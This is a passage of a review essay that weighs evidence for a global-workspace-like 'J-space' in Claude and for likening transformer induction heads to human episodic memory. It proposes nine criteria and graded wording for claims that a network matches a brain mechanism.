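The gap in capacity depends on what one counts. Several lens vectors can belong to one idea, so the team had Claude read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared in the lens at any one time, and only one or two at any one layer. When the words were all animals, almost the whole list appeared after the first few words, including animals Claude had not read yet, so the lens was showing the category rather than a memory of the list. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, point out in their commentary that the count could also be too low, because the lens can show only concepts that have their own token.

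Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition had not been established. Anthropic's team then added an experiment in which they mixed the input for two countries in varying proportions, using sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, Claude's state changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state stayed close to that for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Even when the mixture was evenly balanced, individual sentences produced a state close to that for one of the two countries.

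That result is close to what the theory predicts, but the experiment tests which of two strong signals wins, while ignition in people also concerns whether a weak signal enters the workspace at all. Many classifiers that choose between two labels would also switch sharply. Dehaene and Naccache propose a better test, in which a model that accepts images is shown a picture at gradually rising contrast. The early layers should respond increasingly strongly, while the J-space should stay empty up to some threshold and then switch on. *The Ignition Index* (2026) suggests a useful control, measuring the same kind of transition in state-space models. These language models lack attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer such as Claude pass information from any position to any later one. If they switch just as sharply, the switch is poor evidence of a workspace.

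The absence of loops matters more for some items on the list than for others. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can do anything a recurrent network can do in as many steps as there are layers. Depth may therefore replace recurrence for a question that takes a person half a second. But a person can also hold a thought silently for many seconds, whereas Claude can go beyond its fixed number of layers only by writing words and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache call the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts that Claude has something like a workspace, but adds that a result from a single pass cannot establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

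*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the method to language models that do have loops, meaning that they run the same layers repeatedly. In one, Ouro-2.6B, the name of a passage's language was easier to read from the lens when the task required it. In a version trained further for reasoning, the name was readable whether or not it was relevant. This is consistent with the results from Claude, where "Spanish" was also visible in every task. Researchers therefore have to intervene to find out what a model uses, because they cannot tell from the contents of the lens alone.

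### What the definition builds in

Some of these properties follow, at least in part, from how the researchers defined the J-space. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes this objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. The lens selects directions by their effect on what Claude says, so finding that they have this effect is not a discovery. Hoel notes that the *logit lens*, which reads words from a middle layer as if it were the last one, measures reportability even more directly and finds much of the same structure. He thinks the other properties accompany reportability too, and asks how reportable information could fail to take part in reasoning.

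Gurnee and colleagues agree that the link with report holds by construction. The comparison between 59% and 5% has the same problem, because the researchers divided each concept into a part that affects Claude's words and a remainder, then found that the remainder had less effect on Claude's words.

A similar objection applies to the evidence of broadcasting. Claude's next layer amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens method favours directions that grow from layer to layer and, because it averages over positions, directions that stay steady from one word to the next. Some of the amplification, and some of the persistence of lens contents across a text, must therefore come from how the method selects directions. A fairer control would use directions that grow and persist just as much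 but have no special connection with a word.

The lens may also capture effects over a shorter range than its definition suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the strength of the Jacobians lies in short-range effects and in a few particular positions. And because every lens vector belongs to a token, the method could not have detected a nonverbal workspace. The apparent difference between Claude's verbal workspace and the human one, which also holds images, is therefore not yet evidence that the two differ.

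Hoel's argument is less convincing for reasoning and selectivity, where the predictions could have failed. The "ant" vector is defined as the direction that makes Claude say "ant". That definition doesn't imply that adding the vector will make Claude say "6", because a network could have kept its intermediate results in one format and its potential words in another. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the third commentary, calls it surprising that effects on output words reveal intermediate concepts at all. The definition also doesn't imply that changing Spanish to French will alter the author Claude names but leave its next sentence in Spanish.

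Another result lies well outside the definition. A small set of *attention heads*, which copy information from one position to another, carries lens vectors unusually faithfully. The researchers planted a concept in Claude's state while it read a prompt, then asked it what it had detected. Claude named the concept in up to 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads. Disabling the same number of other heads did not lower the rate.

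### Replications in other models

Nanda's team repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They calculated the lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand, and Anthropic's tests suggest that 25 is enough.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared across languages; recognising misspelt words | Reproduced |
| Changing a report with a swap | Weak effect in the right direction |
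| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Three distinct bands of layers | Four or five overlapping bands |
| Questions with a hidden middle step | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes; multi-step arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The result for hidden middle steps matters most. Suppose the "Paris" vector is roughly the "France" vector plus a direction meaning "capital city". Swapping France for China then also swaps some of Paris for Beijing, and the answer changes without any second step of reasoning. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were of this easy kind. In Claude, the two swaps worked at different depths, which counts against this explanation, but nothing rules it out in Qwen. Nanda attributes the failures with rhymes and arithmetic to a weaker model or to mistakes by his own team. Either is plausible, but it is also possible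 that these properties do not generalise to other models.

The layer structure has been hard to reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into an early "sensory" block, a long workspace and a short "motor" block that prepares the next word. They acknowledge that they chose the later boundary somewhat after the fact. They also note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that showing only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. Hoel reports that another researcher's analysis of open models, which was not an exact replication, found no sharp three-part structure. This result and the overlapping bands in Qwen weaken the claim about the workspace's anatomy more than the claim about its role, because a set of representations could do the same job without sharp borders.

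*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) extended the work by testing whether the J-space helps a model keep track of who did what. The lens displays the J-space as a list of separate words, so seeing "dog", "man" and "bite" does not reveal who bit whom. The study removed the ten strongest lens vectors at the word for an entity in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and measured how much worse the model became at matching entities with roles. The deficit was 0.284, above the minimum of 0.05 set in advance and larger than the deficit from removing random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave deficits of 0.334 and 0.297. The J-space therefore seems to contribute to keeping track of who did what.

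### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the phrase "global workspace" can cover:

1. **A privileged set.** Some representations in the model are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
2. **A privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
3. **A full workspace.** The stream also has the structure that the theory describes: specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcast to every module, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains.

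Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong. Showing that the set forms a stream would require more evidence, since the representations might have little in common beyond their connection with future words. Those useful for arithmetic, for example, might become available by one mechanism and those useful for stories by another. Butlin and colleagues regard the limited capacity, the chains of reasoning and the specialised attention heads as signs of a stream, but not proof. The results for the heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space, so it is hard to say whether its contents compete for entry. Butlin and colleagues do not object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace", but they do not think the paper establishes the full structure.

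Dehaene and Naccache go further, calling the finding a landmark in consciousness research and saying that Claude approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing. They also list what it lacks, including a body, a lasting memory of events and activity when nobody is prompting it. They helped develop the theory and have a stake in the result, because a workspace that arises without anyone designing it would support their view that it is a general solution to the problem of flexible thought. But they also asked for experiments that could have counted against their view.

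Nanda is convinced that models have a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate results, but declines to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. Such a working memory is the most serious rival to the global workspace explanation. A network that solves problems in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere. A common format is useful when many circuits use a result, because each circuit doesn't have to learn its own format, but it is unnecessary when only one circuit uses the result, as with the length of a line. Working memory would account for the France-to-China swap, the spider and ant example, and much of the selectivity. A reader who works in AI raises the same objection in a comment under Hoel's post, arguing that the workspace theory adds no predictions beyond those of efficient storage.

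Global workspace theory adds competition for a scarce resource, sudden entry, and selection that depends on the current contents. The evidence for these features is the weakest. Claude did only moderately worse at mental arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals stopped appearing in the lens within a few words. This looks like one topic displacing another, but it could equally be a working memory that updates when the subject changes. The match between Claude and the brain is therefore best supported on features that many other systems would share.

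Dehaene and Naccache suggested several tests that neuroscientists use to probe consciousness in people, and Anthropic has tried versions of two. One tests the ability to hold back an obvious answer, which requires conscious control in people. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or any other country. With the "France" vector removed from the early layers of the workspace, Claude could name France almost as well as before, but failed to avoid it about five times as often. This result is impressive because damage to a simple store of the country's name should have impaired naming too.

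The other test is based on *trace conditioning*, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap. The theory holds that bridging the gap requires conscious access. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's completions when the gap was long but not when there was none. This may be because longer gaps make the task harder, since damage often affects hard tasks first. A control would need to make the version without a gap equally hard in some other way.

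A third proposal, the *local–global test*, uses sequences of sounds such as AAAAB. After four As, a listener following only the immediate pattern expects another A, while one who has noticed that every sequence ends in B expects a B. The brain registers violations of the immediate pattern even in sleep or coma, but registering violations of the overall rule depends on consciousness. If the J-space has the same role, removing it should stop Claude from predicting the B but not from predicting the A.

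Trying the lens on networks with known structure would also help. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) trains models with a built-in workspace and sets out interventions to check whether they use its broadcast, since a model might learn to solve its task almost without it. Researchers could run Gurnee's experiments on these models and on similar ones that have only an ordinary shared memory. If both kinds pass all five tests, passing them is not evidence of a workspace rather than a shared memory.

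## Criteria to meet before claiming a match

Most of the disputes described so far depended on a check that somebody could have run earlier. The nine criteria below turn those checks into a procedure. They are a proposal that no journal or field has adopted. Each comes with a case that shows why it is needed.

1. Name the kind of claim and the mapping. Say how strong the claim is, from predicting brain activity to running the same algorithm, and list which part of the network corresponds to which part of the brain. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether Claude's lack of recurrent loops counts against its workspace.
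2. Name the rival explanations, and the result that would refute the claim, before running the test. The swap of "France" for "China" fits an ordinary working memory as well as it fits a global workspace.
3. Beat simple baselines and an untrained network, using test data that do not leak. Sentence length and position accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL explained in one set of brain recordings.
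4. Report every run, and every choice made after seeing the brain data. In one search for grid cells, a single run out of 1,086 produced the desired lattice.
5. Show a behavioural signature that the rivals do not predict. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did, yet it could recall up to 256 digits.
6. Intervene in the network, and run the same intervention on matched controls. More than half of the features that one study had linked to a particular word failed an ablation test.
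7. Cite or run a matching intervention in a brain. Recordings alone did not settle whether dopamine bursts carry predictions or prediction errors.
8. List the known differences and say which of them the claim can survive. The contents of the human workspace fade within seconds, for example, whereas Claude can look back at any earlier word.
9. Replicate the result in another model, preferably with another team. Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic, two of the results behind the workspace claim, did not reappear in Qwen.

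The first two criteria take an afternoon to check and require no computing. The brain intervention takes the most resources, and researchers can rarely do it in people, so citing an existing experiment is enough if it manipulates the right state.

### Wording that the evidence permits

A claim that fails some of these criteria may still be worth publishing in weaker terms. The table lists the strongest wording that each level of evidence supports.

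| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The network predicts held-out recordings better than simple and untrained baselines do | "predicts activity in" |
| The match persists on stimuli that separate the claimed distinction from its confounds, and both systems use the distinction | "represents some of the same distinctions as" |
| The network shows a behavioural signature that the rivals do not predict | "behaves like people on this task" |
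| Controlled interventions in the network reveal a role, and brain evidence suggests the same one | "may play a role similar to" |
| Matching interventions in both systems have the same effects, and leave the same things unchanged | "plays the same role as", followed by the effects tested |
| Matching interventions cover every variable of a stated algorithm, and rule out its rivals | "uses the same algorithm as" |

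The rows are not strictly cumulative, since a network can behave like people without anyone having compared its activity with a brain. A claim based on one model should name that model, as in "a layer of GPT2-XL predicts activity in", not "language models predict activity in". The last row is very demanding, and even decades of dopamine experiments have not met it for the textbook version of temporal-difference learning.

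### Induction heads and human recall

A good test case for the criteria is the claim that *induction heads* resemble human episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, if a model reads a list of random words that includes "lamp, goat, river" and later reads "goat" again, the head finds the first "goat" and makes "river" more likely as the next word. Such heads help models with *in-context learning*, which is using information in the prompt without changing the weights.

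*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares these heads with the *context maintenance and retrieval model* (CMR), an influential model of how people recall lists. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a word they studied close to it (*temporal contiguity*), and more often a later word than an earlier one (*forward asymmetry*). Researchers plot this as a curve showing, for each distance in the list (*lag*), the number of times people made a jump of that size divided by the number of times they could have made it.

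CMR explains the curve with a slowly changing mental context. After each word, the context becomes

$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + \beta\, x_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$$

where $x_i$ stands for the new word and $\beta$ sets how fast the context drifts. The model links each word to the context that was present just before it. When a person recalls a word, two things can enter the current context: the word itself, and the old context linked to it. The model then favours words whose own linked contexts resemble the current one.

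Suppose $\beta = 0.6$, so $\rho = 0.8$, and someone has just recalled the third word of a list. The table shows how strongly each source supports the neighbouring words, ignoring anything else still in the context.

| Candidate | Lag | Support from the word itself | Support from its old context | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Second word | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
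| Fourth word | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fifth word | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The word itself supports only later words, because it was not yet part of the context when the person studied the earlier ones. The old context supports earlier and later words equally. Together they give a curve that peaks at +1, falls off in both directions and is higher on the forward side, like the human curve. If $\beta$ is 1 and the old context has no effect, the model recalls the list in exact order, as an ideal induction head would.

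Ji-An and colleagues also mapped the equations of CMR onto a circuit of two attention heads. The first head finds the earlier copy of the current word and retrieves its position, as CMR retrieves the old context. The second uses that position to find the following word. But transformers can also build induction heads with a different circuit, in which the first head stores at each position the word that came before it, and the second finds a position where the stored word matches the current one. No step in this second circuit resembles retrieving an old context. The mapping therefore holds for one known circuit, and Ji-An and colleagues do not know whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

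### How well CMR fits

The team gave 12 language models a list of 100 common words twice and measured each head's *attention score*, the relevance it assigns to an earlier word. The scores of many induction heads, plotted by lag, looked like the human curve. The team then fitted CMR to each curve. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the average remaining error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

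That baseline is weaker than it looks. The error appears to be scaled so that a flat line would score about 1, which would mean the bell curves fitted no better than a flat line. A narrow bell curve centred on +1 can reproduce a single peak there almost exactly, so the fitting procedure may have failed to find it. A more informative baseline would have a peak at +1 and a fading tail, but no context. CMR can also fit heads that attend mostly to the repeated word itself, which is not how people recall lists, so a small error does not show that a head is human-like.

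Training does matter. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 from random weights. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the word at lag +1 rose roughly tenfold.

### What the models recall

The human-like curve describes attention scores, an intermediate step. A head exponentiates its scores to get attention, so a gently sloping curve of scores can become a sharp spike in attention. For example, if lag +1 scores 9 and lag −1 scores 5, lag +1 gets about 55 times as much attention.

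The models' outputs do show a spike. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families 500 words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and measured the probability that each listed word would come next. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between the words' meanings. In most of the models, the probability peaked at lag +1 and was otherwise nearly flat, without the backward half of the human curve. Llama's curve was almost flat throughout, and one version of Mistral tended to repeat the word itself. Bajaj and colleagues call the pattern a "transformer-specific retrieval phenomenon".

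Even that description may be too narrow. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the same group found the +1 preference in two Mamba models, which have no attention heads. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found it in a recurrent network trained on free recall. The preference therefore does not point to one mechanism. The recurrent network also recalled the start of the list very well, which is another human pattern. A network that reads in both directions lacked this advantage for early words, so the advantage may come from processing words in order.

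In fairness to Ji-An and colleagues, predicting the next word is a different task from free recall, and nobody tells the model to recall the list. Mistry and colleagues warn that such differences prevent direct parallels with human memory. The mismatch in outputs is strong evidence that the models do not behave like people on this task, but weaker evidence about what their attention heads could do on another.

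### What ablation shows

Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on ordinary web text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing the same number of random heads did. They caution that other heads may compensate for the missing ones, and that the heads might matter for some property unrelated to memory.

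The later experiments link the heads more closely to ordered copying. Bajaj and colleagues had models repeat lists of 14 letters. The intact Llama 3.1 8B followed a letter with the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without the top 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 random heads. With 100 heads removed, the difference nearly disappeared (0.12 without induction heads and 0.21 without random heads), and in Qwen removing random heads did more harm. Mistry and colleagues used a stricter control, choosing random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, and still found that the random heads had a much smaller effect.

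This evidence supports a role in copying sequences. To test for the role that CMR describes, a researcher could replace the position the first head fetches with that of another word. If the circuit works like CMR, the model should then continue from the new place in the list. The other circuit has no such position to replace.

### Evidence from brains

None of these experiments involves a brain, so the support is indirect and comes through CMR. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, a review, describes recordings in which remembering one item brought back activity associated with its neighbours in time. *Reduced temporal organization of narrative recall* cites evidence that people with amnesia show less temporal contiguity when they recall word lists.

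In *Changing temporal context in human temporal lobe promotes memory of distinct episodes*, El-Kalliny, Wittig and colleagues (2019) recorded from inside the brains of people learning word pairs. How quickly temporal-lobe activity changed was related to how well they remembered, and electrical stimulation altered that speed, which is close to changing $\beta$. A matching experiment would change how quickly a network's record of position drifts and compare the effects on recall in the network and in people.

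Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, come nearer to a paired intervention, but with a different network. They use a recurrent network with attention, an older design from machine translation. The published version of their study compares the network without its attention mechanism to ten patients with medial temporal lobe damage and to 16 healthy people. The intact network also fitted the recall curves of 171 people with less error than CMR, although CMR did better when there was little data. Their mathematical mapping onto CMR is much like Ji-An's. If two such different networks both map onto CMR, the mapping alone cannot show that induction heads in particular are the counterpart of human memory.

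### A head that retrieves time

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and stronger candidate. In the study, 97 people who had recently read *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* judged which of two passages came first. Llama models answered the same questions with the novel in their prompt. Both people and models were near chance for passages close together and better for passages far apart.

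Any imprecise record of position would produce that pattern, so it is a weak signature. However, Pink and colleagues named two rival explanations in advance. The models might retrieve *when* they read a passage, or they might work out the order from the plot. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys the plot, hardly changed accuracy. They then found one attention head in each model that stores a position signal during reading and retrieves it when the model reaches the question. Removing that signal, a single direction in the head's output, brought accuracy close to chance. Amplifying it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%. They used random directions as a control. An untrained model had little of this structure, while Mistral and Qwen each had a similar head.

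The evidence about people is weaker because it is impractical to have 97 of them read a shuffled novel. People may well rely on the plot even though the models do not. Agreement between people and models on individual questions would be a more demanding test than a shared curve, but Pink and colleagues leave open how to improve it.

### The wording earned

| Criterion | Induction heads | What is missing |
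|---|---|---|
| Claim and mapping | Partly met | Which circuit the heads in large models use |
| Rivals and refutation | Not met | A result stated in advance that would count against the claim |
| Baselines | Partly met | A forward peak with a fading tail and no context |
| Runs and choices | Mostly met | Fits beyond the five nearest words on each side |
| Behavioural signature | Not met | Backward recall in the models' outputs |
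| Network intervention | Met for copying | A test of what the first head fetches |
| Brain intervention | Not met | The same change in drift in both systems |
| Differences | Mostly met | Which of them would defeat the claim |
| Replication | Met for the heads | Consistent behaviour across models |

Transformers differ from human memory in many ways. Human context drifts continuously, whereas a transformer's position signals need not. Mistry and colleagues found that attention in most induction heads faded within two to four tokens, while human contiguity appears across a wide range of timescales. A transformer also retains its whole prompt, whereas people forget. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make human-like errors when recognising words from a list but have nearly perfect recall.

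It is fair to say that "in several language models, induction heads support the recall of items in order, and may play a role similar to the forward associations in a model of human recall." It is also fair to say that "one known induction circuit has a structure similar to CMR", because this claim compares two sets of equations. The evidence does not support saying that "language models have episodic memory" or that "induction heads work like the hippocampus". Saying that the head Pink and colleagues found "may play a role similar to the reinstatement of temporal context" is justified when the task is judging order.

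### A logic of inference for interpretability

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes principles that overlap with these criteria. It starts from the premise that every result depends on how it is measured. It then recommends that researchers treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or an attention head, as a hypothesis, and that they distinguish information a network contains from information it uses. It also recommends distinguishing evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does, working out how the parts depend on one another, and looking for what stays the same across conditions.

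The induction-head ablations don't settle whether the heads perform a function themselves or only affect it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this distinction with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The immediate loss came from disturbing other circuits, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does.

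They also say that researchers should apply their principles recursively, not as a "static checklist". This is a reasonable criticism of any numbered procedure, because a researcher might name attention heads in the first step and discover later that heads are the wrong unit. Bajaj and colleagues found that ordered recall depends on heads spread across many layers, while the time signal in Llama is one direction within one head. Either finding is a reason to restate the mapping. But researchers eventually have to state their claim in an abstract, and a list makes it easy to see which evidence is missing.

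The two proposals differ mainly in scope. Hu and colleagues focus on mechanisms inside a model, and say that independent evidence must establish what these reveal about anything else. They do not specify what evidence would be enough to claim a match with a brain mechanism. The other proposal requires a matching intervention and a list of differences in order to set that standard.

### Would the bar exclude claims about monkeys and people?

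Neuroscientists routinely treat an area of the monkey brain as the counterpart of a human one, though few have run matching interventions in both species. The criteria may be too strict if they rule out those claims.

A claim that monkeys and people share a visual mechanism can rest on less evidence than a claim about an AI network, because it starts with a higher probability. Monkeys and people inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, and anatomists can compare the position, cell types and connections of an area without looking at its responses. If this puts the probability of a shared mechanism at 80% before any comparison of activity, a similarity score with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 raises it to 84%. For a claim about a network that starts at 10%, the same score raises the probability to 12.5%.

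Shared ancestry does not justify every claim, though. The experiments that switched dopamine neurons on and off used rats and mice, so extending their results to people requires an inference from shared biology. That inference is good support for claiming that the neurons play a similar role in people, but weaker support for claiming that they use the same algorithm. Some accepted claims about animals would also need milder wording under these criteria, which seems appropriate.

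### Are loose analogies useful?

Analogies between AI and the brain can be productive. The inventors of temporal-difference learning drew on theories of animal learning, and their algorithm later helped neuroscientists understand dopamine. Ji-An's comparison was productive too, because Mistry and colleagues used its method of plotting attention by lag to show how narrow and one-sided the heads' attention is. If a rule had kept the analogy from being published, this evidence against it would have come later.

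The criteria apply to assertions, so a researcher can still write that induction heads "suggest the hypothesis" that human recall uses a similar circuit. Such a hypothesis is more useful if the researcher also names a rival explanation and a result that would refute the hypothesis, because other people then know what to test. Putting the analogy in the title is a problem because far more people will read the title than the caveats. For example, *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* puts its warning against direct parallels with human memory in the limitations section.
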